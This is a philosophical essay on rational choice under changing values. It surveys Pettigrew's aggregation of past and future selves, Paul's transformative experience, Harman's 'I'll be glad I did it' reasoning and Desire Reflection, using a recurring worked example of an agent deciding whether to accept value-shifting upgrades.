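The potential addict changes only once, but a self-improving agent might change many times. Suppose that an agent's values are a direction in a plane, like a compass bearing, and that it produces output in that direction. Each self measures output by how far it extends in the direction of that self's own values. The agent starts with an output of 1. Each upgrade multiplies its output by 1.2 and turns its values by 20 degrees. If the agent declines an upgrade, it gets no further offers. To the first self, n upgrades are worth 1.2ⁿ × cos(20n°).

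| Upgrades | Output | Turn in values | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 20° | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 40° | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 60° | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 80° | 0.36 |

The first self wants to take one upgrade and stop. But every later self, by its own values, also gains 13% from one more upgrade. A naive agent offered four upgrades takes all of them, with each self planning to stop after the next one. The first self ends up with 0.36, much less than if it had declined them all.

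A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the last offer:

1. A self with one offer left accepts it, because one upgrade multiplies the value of what it has by 1.13.
2. A self with two offers left knows that if it accepts one, its successor will accept the other. Two upgrades multiply the value by 1.10, so it accepts.
3. A self with three offers left knows that accepting one leads to all three. This would multiply the value by 0.86, so it declines.
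4. A self with four offers left can accept one, knowing that its successor will decline the next.

The sophisticated agent therefore takes one upgrade, as the first self wants. This is partly luck, because it depends on how many upgrades are on offer. With five on offer, the first self knows that if it accepts one, its successor will face four and take one more. It prefers two upgrades to none, so it accepts. If it could bind its successors, it would take only one, and it would give up as much as 0.02 units of value to be able to bind them.

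When six upgrades are on offer, accepting the first would lead to three, so the sophisticated agent declines them all. Binding would be worth 0.13 to the first self. Resolute choice looks most attractive in this case because the second self would benefit too.

| Outcome with six on offer | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One upgrade, then stop | 1.13 | 1.20 |
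| One upgrade, then the second self breaks the plan | 0.86 | 1.32 |

One upgrade is better than none by the values of both selves, as one episode was for the television viewer. The second self still has a motive to break the plan, but it can recognise that without the plan it wouldn't exist and its values would be less well served. This argument fails when five upgrades are on offer, because without a plan the agent would take two, which the second self prefers to one. Sticking to the first self's plan would then be a pure sacrifice for values the second self no longer fully shares.

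### Schelling fences

Scott Alexander described a similar slide in the essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). In this version of the pill example, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He might reasonably take five and give the money to charity. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has 95% of the original reluctance and is comfortable going down to 90%. If each successive Gandhi is willing to lose another five points of reluctance, he ends up a murderer. These Gandhis are naive planners, like the agent that takes all four upgrades.

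Refusing even the first pill would be a pity, so Alexander suggests a limit that he calls a Schelling fence. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate by settling on an option that stands out, even if it is otherwise arbitrary.

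A forfeit has to matter to the self it is meant to restrain. With five upgrades on offer, the second self would gain 0.15 by its own values from taking one more, so it must stand to lose more than that. If the agent puts up 1 unit of output in the direction of its original values, forfeiting it would be a loss of 0.94 to the second self, but only 0.17 to a self that had taken four upgrades. Similarly, Gandhi's friend should hold something that a less peaceful Gandhi would still want.

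A fence can sometimes hold without any forfeit. Suppose the offers never run out, so there is no last offer to reason backwards from. All the selves expect the agent to stop after one upgrade, but to continue to the fourth if it passes that point. The second self must then choose between stopping and taking three more upgrades, so it stops. Fences after the second and fifth upgrades would work equally well, as would fences at the start and after the third. Because several patterns are self-enforcing, the selves need some way to settle on the same one, such as a conspicuous line.

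### How much depends on foresight

The sophisticated agent does well in these examples because it knows exactly how many upgrades are coming and what each will do. If four upgrades are on offer but each self looks only two ahead, the first self expects to take two and finds this acceptable. The next self does the same, and the agent takes all four, just like a naive one. If each self looks three ahead, the first self declines, and the agent misses an upgrade it should have taken.

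A dishonest seller could also defeat backward induction by announcing that each upgrade is the last. An agent that believed this every time would accept all four, since one final upgrade always looks worthwhile. If the first self had bound its successors to stop after one, the announcements would make no difference.

Small errors in predicting how values will change also matter. With four upgrades on offer, an agent using backward induction accepts just one only if each upgrade turns its values by between about 18.2 and 23.0 degrees. An agent that thought the turn was 18 degrees would decline all four. If only three were on offer, the same agent would accept them all, expecting them to be worth 1.02 to the first self when they are actually worth 0.86.

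Binding tolerates small errors better, but it does not protect against large ones. A first self that believed the turn was 18 degrees would bind its successors to stop after two upgrades instead of one, and would lose only 0.02. If it believed that each upgrade turned its values by only 10 degrees, it would choose all four and get 0.36. The first self could take one upgrade and measure the turn before deciding on the next, but the second self would decide what to do about the result unless the first had already bound it.

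## The case for counting an agent's past and future selves

The planners in Strotz's and Hammond's examples try to predict their later selves or bind them. Pettigrew would instead give those selves a share in the decision. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he argues for the aggregation standard, under which people treat their selves at different times as members of a group and choose by a weighted average of what the members value. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) had already described the most prudent life similarly, as one in which a person always tries to fit together and satisfy past, present and future desires.

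### Three simpler answers

One way to avoid the problem is to deny that values change, as Stigler and Becker did. Suppose someone prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and a friend asks on Monday which to deliver on Friday. The answer is chocolate, because the person has wanted a pleasant taste all week and only the food that provides it has changed.

Pettigrew accepts this account of ice cream. To extend it to Aneri, who is choosing between careers in conservation and the police, we would have to find something she wants throughout her life. The best candidate is getting whatever she approves of at the time, so each moment of her life counts according to how well it suits her self at that moment.

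That view cannot account for some projects that are worth pursuing. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Chinara wants to have written a novel. She would go on wanting this through years of drafting, but would stop caring once the book was finished. She would never have a finished novel while she still wanted one, so the view gives her no reason to write, although working towards something one values is not irrational. The view also makes values too easy to abandon. Aneri would have to join the police however much the job changed her, as long as it satisfied her new values slightly better than conservation would satisfy her old ones.

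Another answer appeals to people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys reality television may wish they enjoyed Handel, and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested something close to using such higher-order wishes to decide. But these wishes can change too. Someone who is happy not to want children may become a parent who is happy to want them, and appealing to a third level of wishes only postpones the question. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher-order wish should take priority. Someone who wishes they preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by learning to like Handel or by dropping the wish.

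The most ambitious answer is that changes in value are changes in belief about a single correct utility function, and that what people value at any time is their best estimate of it. In Pettigrew's example, Effie is 20 and thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. By age 30, she will be 90% confident of one figure or the other, and will value that life at either 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these two valuations are equally likely, and their average is 5, so her present valuation already takes her later ones into account.

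This would be an elegant solution if the correct utility function existed. Pettigrew agrees that some things are objectively better than others. For example, destroying the world is worse than scratching a finger. But the view also requires a fact about exactly how much better or worse it is to study particle physics than to play in a band, and he finds it extremely implausible that there is one.

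### Combining the selves

If values really change and no single set is correct, one approach is to combine them. Social choice theory studies how to combine the judgements of a group, and the first decision is which judgements to use. Rankings leave out too much. Suppose three selves value one option at 10, 4 and 7, and another at 1, 5 and 3. In a different life, they value the first at 5, 1 and 6, and the second at 4, 10 and 4. The rankings are the same in both lives, but the first option has the higher average in the first life (7 against 3) and the lower average in the second (4 against 6).

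Combining expected utilities can also mislead, because people may agree for conflicting reasons. In Pettigrew's example, Isaak and Jeremy are choosing a restaurant but don't know which of two pairs of menus, X or Y, the restaurants are serving tonight.

| | Chance of X | Silvio's if X | Silvio's if Y | Thai Garden if X | Thai Garden if Y | Expected: Silvio's | Expected: Thai Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
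| Isaak | 10% | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Jeremy | 90% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Average of the two | 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Both men prefer Silvio's. But if we average their beliefs and utilities first and then calculate expected utilities, as in the last row, Thai Garden wins. Pettigrew prefers this method because beliefs and utilities are the reasons behind a verdict, and the men disagree about those reasons even though they agree on Silvio's.

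For a single person's selves, though, he averages only the utilities and uses the person's present beliefs. Someone who has just taken psilocybin may expect to be sure in ten minutes that they are floating in outer space, but that expectation is no reason to believe it now. When a later belief does carry information, the present self can learn from it in the usual way.

Pettigrew uses an analogy to explain why he treats beliefs and utilities differently. Suppose one person has to decide for a group. If she listens to everyone's opinions and then relies on her own best estimate of the facts, nobody can call her unfair, because they were all trying to find the same truth. But if she relies only on her own values, the others can complain that she has ignored theirs.

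The analogy is attractive, but it assumes that selves can have complaints against each other. A time-slice theorist could reply that the present self may treat later selves as other people, and that it isn't irrational to be unfair to other people.

Pettigrew's rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ P(s‖a) × Σᵢ αₛᵢ × Uₛᵢ(a & s)

This is the expected utility formula. It still uses the agent's present beliefs, but it replaces the single utility function with a weighted average of the utility functions of the agent's different selves. A state now includes what the agent values at each time, so the formula treats uncertainty about future values like any other uncertainty. Uₛᵢ is the utility function of the agent's i-th self in state s, and αₛᵢ is that self's weight. The weights in each state add up to 1.

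We can apply the rule to the upgrade if we assume for now that a unit of A matters as much to the present agent as a unit of B would to its successor. Refusing scores 10 whatever the weights are, because the agent would keep wanting A. If the present self has weight w and the successor has weight 1 − w, accepting scores 6w + 24(1 − w).

| Weight on the present self | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
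| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 | 10 | 24 |

The agent should accept if w is below 7/9, or about 78%. Aneri's choice has the same structure. In Pettigrew's figures, she values the conservation job at 5 and the police job at 3, but would value the police job at 10 after joining. She should therefore join if her present self's weight is below 5/7.

The first row of the table is the present-goal standard and the last is the later-goal standard, so the aggregation standard includes both as extreme cases. Pettigrew calls the present-goal standard a tyranny of the current self, because it lets people give up their present values only when doing so serves those values. Bostrom could accept this description but deny that it identifies a fault.

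### Why a weighted average?

There are other ways to combine numbers, such as multiplying them or taking the median. Pettigrew defends averaging with a principle of minimal mutilation, under which a compromise shouldn't be further from anyone's view than it needs to be. Suppose three friends value two activities as follows.

| | Cinema | Darts |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3 | 6 |
| Pepijn | 8 | 9 |
| Quentin | 6 | 3 |
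| Compromise 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Compromise 2 | 6 | 4 |

If we plot these values on a graph, the second compromise is closer than the first to all three friends, so nobody has reason to prefer the first. The weighted averages of the friends' values form the triangle with the friends at its corners. From any point outside the triangle, we can move closer to all three friends at once, but any move from a point inside it takes us further from at least one of them.

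The proof uses straight-line distance, which Pettigrew derives from five conditions. One is that the distance between two people doesn't change when they consider an extra option and agree about it. The conditions are fairly plausible, but the argument still assumes that the agent wants a compromise. An agent that doesn't want one can put all the weight on its present self, which also counts as a weighted average.

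The economist John Harsanyi had derived a similar formula in a different way in 1955. His aggregation theorem assumes that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, ranks gambles by expected utility using the same probabilities. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

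For example, suppose one outcome is worth 10 to the first self and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second, and a third is worth 5 to each. Both selves are indifferent between the third outcome and a coin toss between the other two, so the group has to be indifferent as well. A weighted sum of their utilities always meets this requirement, but multiplying them gives the first two outcomes, and therefore the coin toss, a score of 0 and the third outcome a score of 25.

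Isaak and Jeremy aren't a counterexample to the theorem, because they have different beliefs. Pettigrew cites a result by Philippe Mongin that a group whose members have different beliefs often can't both respect their unanimous preferences and rank its options by expected utility. Pettigrew's rule avoids this conflict by applying the present self's beliefs to every self's utilities, but it sometimes goes against a preference that all the selves share.

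Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed group, which is a bigger obstacle to using it here. The agent's decision determines who is in the group, since the self that wants B will exist only if the agent accepts the upgrade. The theorem therefore supports adding up the utilities of selves that will exist either way, but it doesn't settle how to compare lives that contain different selves.

### How much each self should count

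The answer for the upgrade depends entirely on the weights, and the rule requires only that they add up to 1. Pettigrew thinks some weights are more reasonable than others, even though rationality rules out very few. He uses Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness to give more weight to selves that are more like the present one, for instance because they share its values and memories (Burri 2022, *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*). This protects people from alienation and stops them from dropping their values whenever they could satisfy other values better.

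If the agent's successor would care only about B and remember little, its weight might well fall below the 2/9 needed for the agent to accept the upgrade. The agent would be more likely to accept an upgrade that left most of its values in place.

Past selves can count too. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but now wants only to study physics. On the same day, she receives offers of a place in a band and a place at university. According to Burri, Pettigrew gives weight to past selves with different values if the present self justly benefits from their sacrifices. If Blandine had spent years saving for a music career and could now use the money to study physics, her earlier self would have some claim on her.

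Giving weight to past selves could change the decision about the upgrade. With a weight of 0.6 on the present self and 0.4 on the successor, accepting scores 13.2. If half of the successor's weight goes instead to past selves that also wanted A, accepting scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 24 = 9.6, and the agent declines.

Burri objects that the theory gives little practical guidance. In one example, Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but knows that when he retires, he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. His case resembles that of Parfit's Russian nobleman. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign, because Fernando is closer to his present self than to his retired one.

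Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give her later self more weight because that self's values are morally better. The theory can accommodate this, but it could accommodate almost any other consideration too. Pettigrew does not claim to list everything that makes weights reasonable, and Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

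Economists can avoid this difficulty by treating the weight as a fact about a person. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), B. Douglas Bernheim and colleagues model people who adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. These people evaluate a future outcome using both their current worldview and the one they expect to have, and the weight they give each depends on a trait called mindset flexibility. In the upgrade example, an agent would accept if it gave its anticipated worldview a weight of more than 2/9. This calculation is the same as Pettigrew's without past selves, but the economists use it to predict what a person with a given flexibility will do and leave open how flexible anyone ought to be.

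### Measuring different selves on one scale

So far, we have assumed that A matters as much to the present agent as B would to its successor. The philosopher R. A. Briggs questioned whether we can compare the utilities of different selves at all, much as economists have long questioned comparisons between people.

Pettigrew thinks that desires really differ in strength. The more strongly people want something, the more disappointed they are not to get it, and the more they will risk for it. Harsanyi gave the example of someone who risks their life to escape a government that has excluded them from higher education.

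Gambles can measure how strongly a person wants an outcome. The scale runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 100 for their best. If they are indifferent between some other outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome has a utility of 70. This gives each self a scale, but it doesn't provide a way to compare utilities between selves.

Pettigrew considers several ways to connect them:

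- Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each person's position and ranking the results, such as being Ben with one outcome against being Camille with another. But people may be unable to imagine themselves as a later self with very different values.
- The zero-one rule gives every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. This implies that people value a lemon ice cream more after thinking of a new and more horrible way for life to go, since everything else then moves up the scale.
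- Jacob Ross, writing about uncertainty between moral theories, suggested finding outcomes that all the theories value equally. Aneri might think that becoming a police officer wouldn't affect how much she values eating chocolate ice cream. But every fully described outcome also includes her job, which she will value differently.

The third approach can still provide a common unit, because the difference that chocolate makes to an otherwise identical outcome may stay the same. For a fixed group of people, a common unit would be enough, because adding 5 to the value one member assigns to every option raises every option's score equally.

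But the selves' utility scales also need a common zero, as the upgrade shows. Subtracting 20 from every utility the successor assigns doesn't change its preferences, but it turns the 24 into 4. With equal weights, accepting now scores 5 instead of 15. Refusing still scores 10, because the successor doesn't exist if the agent refuses, so the recommendation switches from accepting to refusing.

Pettigrew's solution is to match differences. Suppose that before joining the police, Aneri valued being an officer who eats vanilla ice cream at 2, and being one who eats chocolate at 3. After joining, she judges that she values the chocolate outcome more than she used to, by as much as the original gap between the two flavours, so her later self values it at 4. A second such comparison, with a different outcome, fixes the whole scale, just as two readings are enough to work out how to convert Celsius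 to Fahrenheit.

This is more plausible than the alternatives because it doesn't require people to sense the absolute strength of their desires. But the earlier self has to make the decision, and the later self is in the best position to make the comparison, so Aneri must predict what she will later judge. If a software agent's successor kept no record of how much the agent used to want A, neither self would be able to compare the two sets of desires directly.

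### When the weights shift

Even with a common scale, the rule's advice can change depending on how finely the agent describes the possible outcomes. Pettigrew adapts this objection from Matthias Hild and illustrates it with two friends, Maura and Noni, who are choosing between seeing a film called *Washington* and staying at home, which they both value at 0. The film is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% sure that it is the biography. Noni would value the drama at 3 and the biography at −5, and is 75% sure that it is the drama.

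Each of them therefore expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from the film. If we average the value they place on "seeing *Washington*", we get 1, so they should go. But if we average the value they place on each kind of film, we get −1 for both kinds, so they should stay at home. The two methods can also give different answers for one person's selves if their beliefs and values both change.

Pettigrew replies that one should describe outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not change any self's utilities. Maura and Noni should therefore stay at home. The reply makes the rule consistent but very demanding, because an agent has to anticipate everything any of its possible selves might care about.

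The advice can also change over time if the weights depend on closeness to whichever self is deciding. Suppose Fernando now values the donation at 10 and the portraits at 4, and that these values will swap when he retires. Each self gives itself a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. The working Fernando scores the donation at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and the portraits at 5.8, so he chooses the donation. The retired Fernando gets the opposite result, so he would pay to cancel an agreement that he was earlier willing to pay for.

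The philosopher Arif Ahmed objected to discounting by connectedness because it can leave people open to this kind of exploitation. Pettigrew responds that being exploitable doesn't make a person irrational, which fits the modest conclusion others have drawn about money pumps.

Fernando could avoid the problem by fixing the weights permanently, say at 0.6 for his working self and 0.4 for his retired self. Both selves would then score the donation at 7.6 and the portraits at 6.4. But the retired Fernando would have to give more weight to his distant past self than to his present one, and Pettigrew favoured closer selves to prevent this sort of alienation. It seems hard to keep plans stable while giving closer selves more weight.

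### Selves that are easy to satisfy

An agent that gives any weight to its later selves might try to raise its score by becoming easier to satisfy, like the hedonistic agent that rewrites its utility function to always return 1. Pettigrew objects on similar grounds to the view that values never change, doubting that people really value something if they would accept any change in their values that left them better satisfied. His own rule offers some protection, because it still counts the present self and gives little weight to a very different successor.

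This protection can fail if the upgrade promises enough satisfaction. If the upgraded agent would produce 1,000 units of B instead of 24, the current agent should accept the upgrade as long as it gives its successor a weight of more than about 0.4%. To prevent this, the agent would have to give no weight to sufficiently different selves, or reduce their weight further as the promised satisfaction grew. Closeness might justify the first option, but it doesn't justify the second, because being more productive doesn't make a successor less similar to the agent.

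The seriousness of the problem depends partly on which common scale we use. Suppose a successor would want only to own a pebble, and only mildly. Under the zero-one rule, giving it a pebble would earn the highest possible score. If we match differences instead, as Pettigrew recommends, the pebble would add little because the desire for it is weak. But an agent that can rewrite its desires may be able to make them intense as well as easy to satisfy.

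The problem is worse for a view that leaves out the present self. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) considers someone who would prefer to be single if they married and to be married if they stayed single. Suppose the values are as follows.

| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| If they marry | 4 | 7 |
| If they stay single | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist argues that a life should be judged by how people feel about it while they are leading it, not by how they would have felt if they had never led it. This excludes the 7 and the 8, and since 6 is more than 4, the person should stay single, despite the regrets. Pettigrew's formula is similar in that a self counts towards a state's score only if it exists in that state. But his formula also includes the self making the decision, who may dislike both lives or strongly prefer one.

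If we apply Bykvist's principle to the period after the upgrade, the agent should compare 24 with 10 and accept the upgrade. Under the principle alone, the agent should also take a pill that would make it delighted with whatever happened. This may be less strange than it sounds, because Bykvist is asking what is prudent, and being easily delighted could well be good for people. But an agent that wants only A may not care how happy its successor will be.

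## Transformative experience and the approval of the later self

So far, the agent facing the upgrade has known exactly what its successor would want and produce, but people rarely know this much about the choices that change them most. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Before such an experience, people can't tell how much they will value it, and their present and later preferences about whether to have it may differ.

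### Becoming a vampire, becoming a parent

Paul's summary of the book, *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), opens with Dracula offering someone a single chance to become a vampire, with no way back. Friends who have accepted are delighted, including one who used to be disgusted by the idea of drinking blood. They all say that only a vampire can understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is hard to assess, because the bite may have altered what they want.

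Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. A first taste of durian, a fruit with a unique flavour, is usually only epistemically transformative, while becoming a vampire is transformative in both ways. The upgrade, as described so far, is only personally transformative, because the agent knows all the figures.

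Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies the argument to having a first child:

1. Many people decide by imagining what it would be like to have a child and comparing that with a childless life.
2. To choose rationally in this way, they need at least a rough value for each experience.
3. They can't know what it is like to have a child of their own until they have one.
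4. So they can't value the experience beforehand, and this way of choosing isn't rational.

To support the third step, Paul borrows Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves, she learns what it is like to see red. Paul adds that an ordinary person in Mary's position couldn't know beforehand whether red would delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Someone without children is in the same position, because nothing they have experienced is similar enough to having a child to extrapolate from.

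The conclusion applies equally to people who stay childless because they imagine they would dislike being parents, but not to people who choose on other grounds, such as a wish to pass on their genes, if those grounds outweigh what the experience would be like.

According to *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), Paul's argument threatens decision theory only if utilities explain and justify choices, as Pettigrew holds, rather than merely summarising preferences.

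The third step is the easiest to dispute. *Expecting the Unexpected* replies that a new experience resembles familiar ones, and that this partial knowledge is often enough to estimate how desirable it would be. Someone who has spent years raising a younger brother, for example, surely knows something about parenthood. The reply is less convincing for becoming a vampire, which is less like anything familiar.

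### Choosing the discovery

Paul's own solution is for prospective parents to ask whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become, not whether they would enjoy it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* explains that this discovery is valuable in itself, whether the experience turns out to be good or bad.

People can often answer this question in advance, so the proposal helps with the first half of the problem. But going blind would also be a discovery, and few people would choose it. If one discovery is worth more than another, that is probably because of what people expect to find, and Paul says they can't know that.

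The proposal also depends on how much people value discovery now, and their later selves may think it wasn't worth what they gave up. The proposal therefore looks like the present-goal standard applied to people who want to make the discovery. An agent that cares only about A places no value on discovering what it is like to want B. It would accept the upgrade for the sake of discovery only if it valued the discovery more than the 4 units of A it would lose.

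### Treating later utilities as unknown quantities

Pettigrew replies that decision theory was designed for uncertainty and needs no special treatment for uncertainty about one's own later utilities. As Randell (2023) describes the method in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, the agent lists the utilities it might come to have, estimates the probability of each from statistics and other people's testimony, and calculates expected utility as usual. If a woman has a 70% chance of valuing parenthood at 9 and a 30% chance of valuing it at 2, its expected value is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9. If she values a childless life at 6, she should have the child, even though she can't imagine what it will be like. To deal with the change in her values as well, Pettigrew adds the weighted average of selves.

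We can apply this method to an upgrade with uncertain effects. Suppose 100 similar agents have already accepted the upgrade. Forty still want A and make 20 units of it. The other sixty now want only B and make 24 units of B and 6 of A.

| Standard | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Present goals | 10 | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 6 = 11.6 |
| Later goals, on a common scale | 10 | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 24 = 22.4 |

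The agent can fill in the first row by counting units of A, without knowing what it is like to want B. Paul's first problem applies much less to an agent whose goals concern the outside world than to people who care about how their lives will feel.

Paul objects to relying on statistics because other people can report what an experience was like for them but not what it will be like for someone else. We expect people to weigh such advice from their own point of view, especially when they will be responsible for a child. The objection suggests that following the statistics would make the choice less authentically the person's own, but it doesn't show that doing so is irrational. Paul wants choices to be both rational and authentic.

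Randell objects to Pettigrew's method of measuring utilities by the gambles people would accept in place of a sure outcome. The method assumes that a chance of something is valuable only because of what it might bring. But for mountaineers, danger is part of what makes a climb worthwhile. Teachers who stay committed among jaded colleagues may be proud of it partly because they could have become jaded too. Without that risk, teaching would be a different and less valuable experience, so comparing a gamble with teaching as a sure thing measures the wrong outcome.

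Pettigrew could answer that the description of the outcome should include having run the risk. However, it is hard to see how anyone could be offered that outcome for certain. The objection seems sound for the experiences it covers, but it does not apply to the agent in the table, which values only units of A.

### “I'll be glad I did it”

A person who can't judge the value of a change beforehand may ask instead whether they will approve of it afterwards, which is the everyday form of the later-goal standard. *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) begins with a case where this works well. Harman is choosing between working on a paper and seeing a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should.

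A fourteen-year-old girl could reason in the same way about having a baby. She would love the child and be glad she had it. But this is a poor reason to have a baby at fourteen instead of waiting until she is older.

Some bad cases are easy to explain because the later gladness is unreasonable, as when a drug makes someone happy about choices that were ruining their life. But the young mother may know that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. Harman argues that she can still reasonably prefer that the child she loves exists.

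Harman thinks the faulty reasoning depends on a principle called Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if someone reasonably expects that they will later have a reasonable preference and be in at least as good a position to know and judge things, they should have that preference now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth. But what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love, and the girl doesn't yet love a child she hasn't conceived.

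Harman's more controversial example concerns parents who could give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they don't, they will probably come to love the deaf adult their child becomes and be glad they refused. Harman believes the implant would be better for the child but acknowledges that this is disputed. To refute the principle, Harman needs only the weaker claim that the parents' future gladness doesn't oblige them to prefer refusing now.

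One might object that the girl will be glad whichever choice she makes, so the reasoning defeats itself. Harman agrees that this shows the reasoning is mistaken but denies that it explains the mistake. If it were the whole explanation, both choices might still seem reasonable, but having a baby at fourteen is not reasonable. Choosing the option she would be gladder about doesn't solve the problem either. A mother of four who is barely coping might be far gladder about having a fifth child than about having stopped at four, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence does.

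Harman argues that later gladness can be evidence that a choice is the better one. In Harman's example, working on a paper is the better choice, and Harman will be glad of it for that reason. Later gladness doesn't support a choice if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

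The successor in the upgrade example approves because it cares about B, a similar kind of attachment, so the original agent learns almost nothing from its approval. Suppose an agent thinks an upgrade is equally likely to yield 14 or 6 units of A, so accepting is worth 10, the same as refusing. It then receives a reliable forecast that its successor will be glad. If the successor will be glad because of B, the forecast barely changes the odds for A, and accepting is still worth about 10.

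- If the successor would still want A, it might be glad in 90% of the good cases and 10% of the bad ones. The forecast raises the probability of a good result to 90%, and accepting is now worth 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 6 = 13.2.
- If the upgrade would make the successor glad in every case, the probability stays at 50%, and accepting is still worth 10.

On Harman's view, whether a change counts as learning or corruption therefore depends on why the later self approves of it. The approval supports the change only if it reflects something the earlier self already had reason to care about. This test is broader than the present-goal standard because people may have reason to care about things they currently ignore. But it isn't obvious what those things would be for an agent that wants only A.

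### Should present desires match foreseen ones?

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, defends a principle inspired by Edith Piaf's song about regretting nothing. Rational people, on this view, shouldn't be able to foresee that they will regret their decisions. Arntzenius's more precise version, Desire Reflection, is

Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)]

Here Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to the agent now, and the right-hand side is how desirable the agent expects to find it later.

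The informal maxim allows either choice about the upgrade, because the agent will have no regrets either way. The equation is stricter, and an agent that is certain it will accept violates it. That agent now assigns 10 to refusing and 6 to accepting, but expects to assign them 0 and 24 later. Changing the scale can't make these values match, because the ranking of the two options is reversed. An agent that is certain it will refuse satisfies the equation, as would one that was going to accept and already wanted B. The principle doesn't favour either of these two agents over the other.

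Arntzenius's main argument needs only the weaker principle that new evidence alone should never cause a mismatch. If a friend started with the same beliefs and utilities as you, has since learned more, and may advise you but not explain, you should take the friend's advice. For the same reason, you should trust a future self who differs from you only in having more evidence. The agent's successor doesn't qualify, because it has a different goal. On this view, a change of mind counts as learning if evidence produced it while the agent's utilities stayed fixed. We applied the same test to the hunter who watched a film about deer.

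Even the weaker principle may demand too much. In Schwarz's *Desire Reflection*, a woman can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, a clerical error still gives her a 0.01% chance of winning. She should obviously buy the ticket. Later, she learns whether she has won but has forgotten whether she bought it. Whatever the result, she will hope she didn't buy the ticket, because she would then have saved a dollar, and she can be sure of this in advance.

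Her later wish is a bad guide because, when she forms it, she treats the result as settled, even though buying the ticket made winning likely. Arntzenius showed that an agent that judges acts by their effects can satisfy the weaker principle, but the proof covers only information about how things stood before the act. The friend's advice is safest under the same restriction. A later self's opinion deserves trust when it reflects evidence about facts that the decision didn't affect.

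### Approval that a nudge produces

Governments face a version of this problem when they try to influence people's choices for their own good. A nudge presents the same options in a different way, as when a cafeteria lists healthy food first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it influences would judge themselves better off afterwards, given enough time and information. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses Paul and Sunstein's worry that a nudge may pass this test only because it has changed the values people use to judge it.

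Pettigrew gives two examples of a person the government might nudge into adopting a child.

| | Value of child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The happy parent would rather not adopt, but would be very glad afterwards to have adopted, so the nudge passes. An obvious fix is to require approval both before and after. That blocks this nudge but allows the second one, because the unhappy parent prefers adopting at both times. The unhappy parent would end up with a life they value at 12, when by not adopting they could have had one they would go on valuing at 120.

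Pettigrew keeps the repair but applies it to the weighted average of the person's selves. If the present self has three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38 for the happy parent, while staying child-free scores 12. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores 99 and staying child-free scores 120. The government may therefore nudge the happy parent toward adopting, but not the unhappy parent.

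The second verdict is an improvement, but the first brings the original worry back. The nudge passes because it would create a self that rates the result very highly. The present self would need more than about 97% of the weight to block it. Likewise, accepting the upgrade scores slightly higher than refusing it with these weights, so a seller could legitimately nudge the agent into an upgrade it would otherwise decline.

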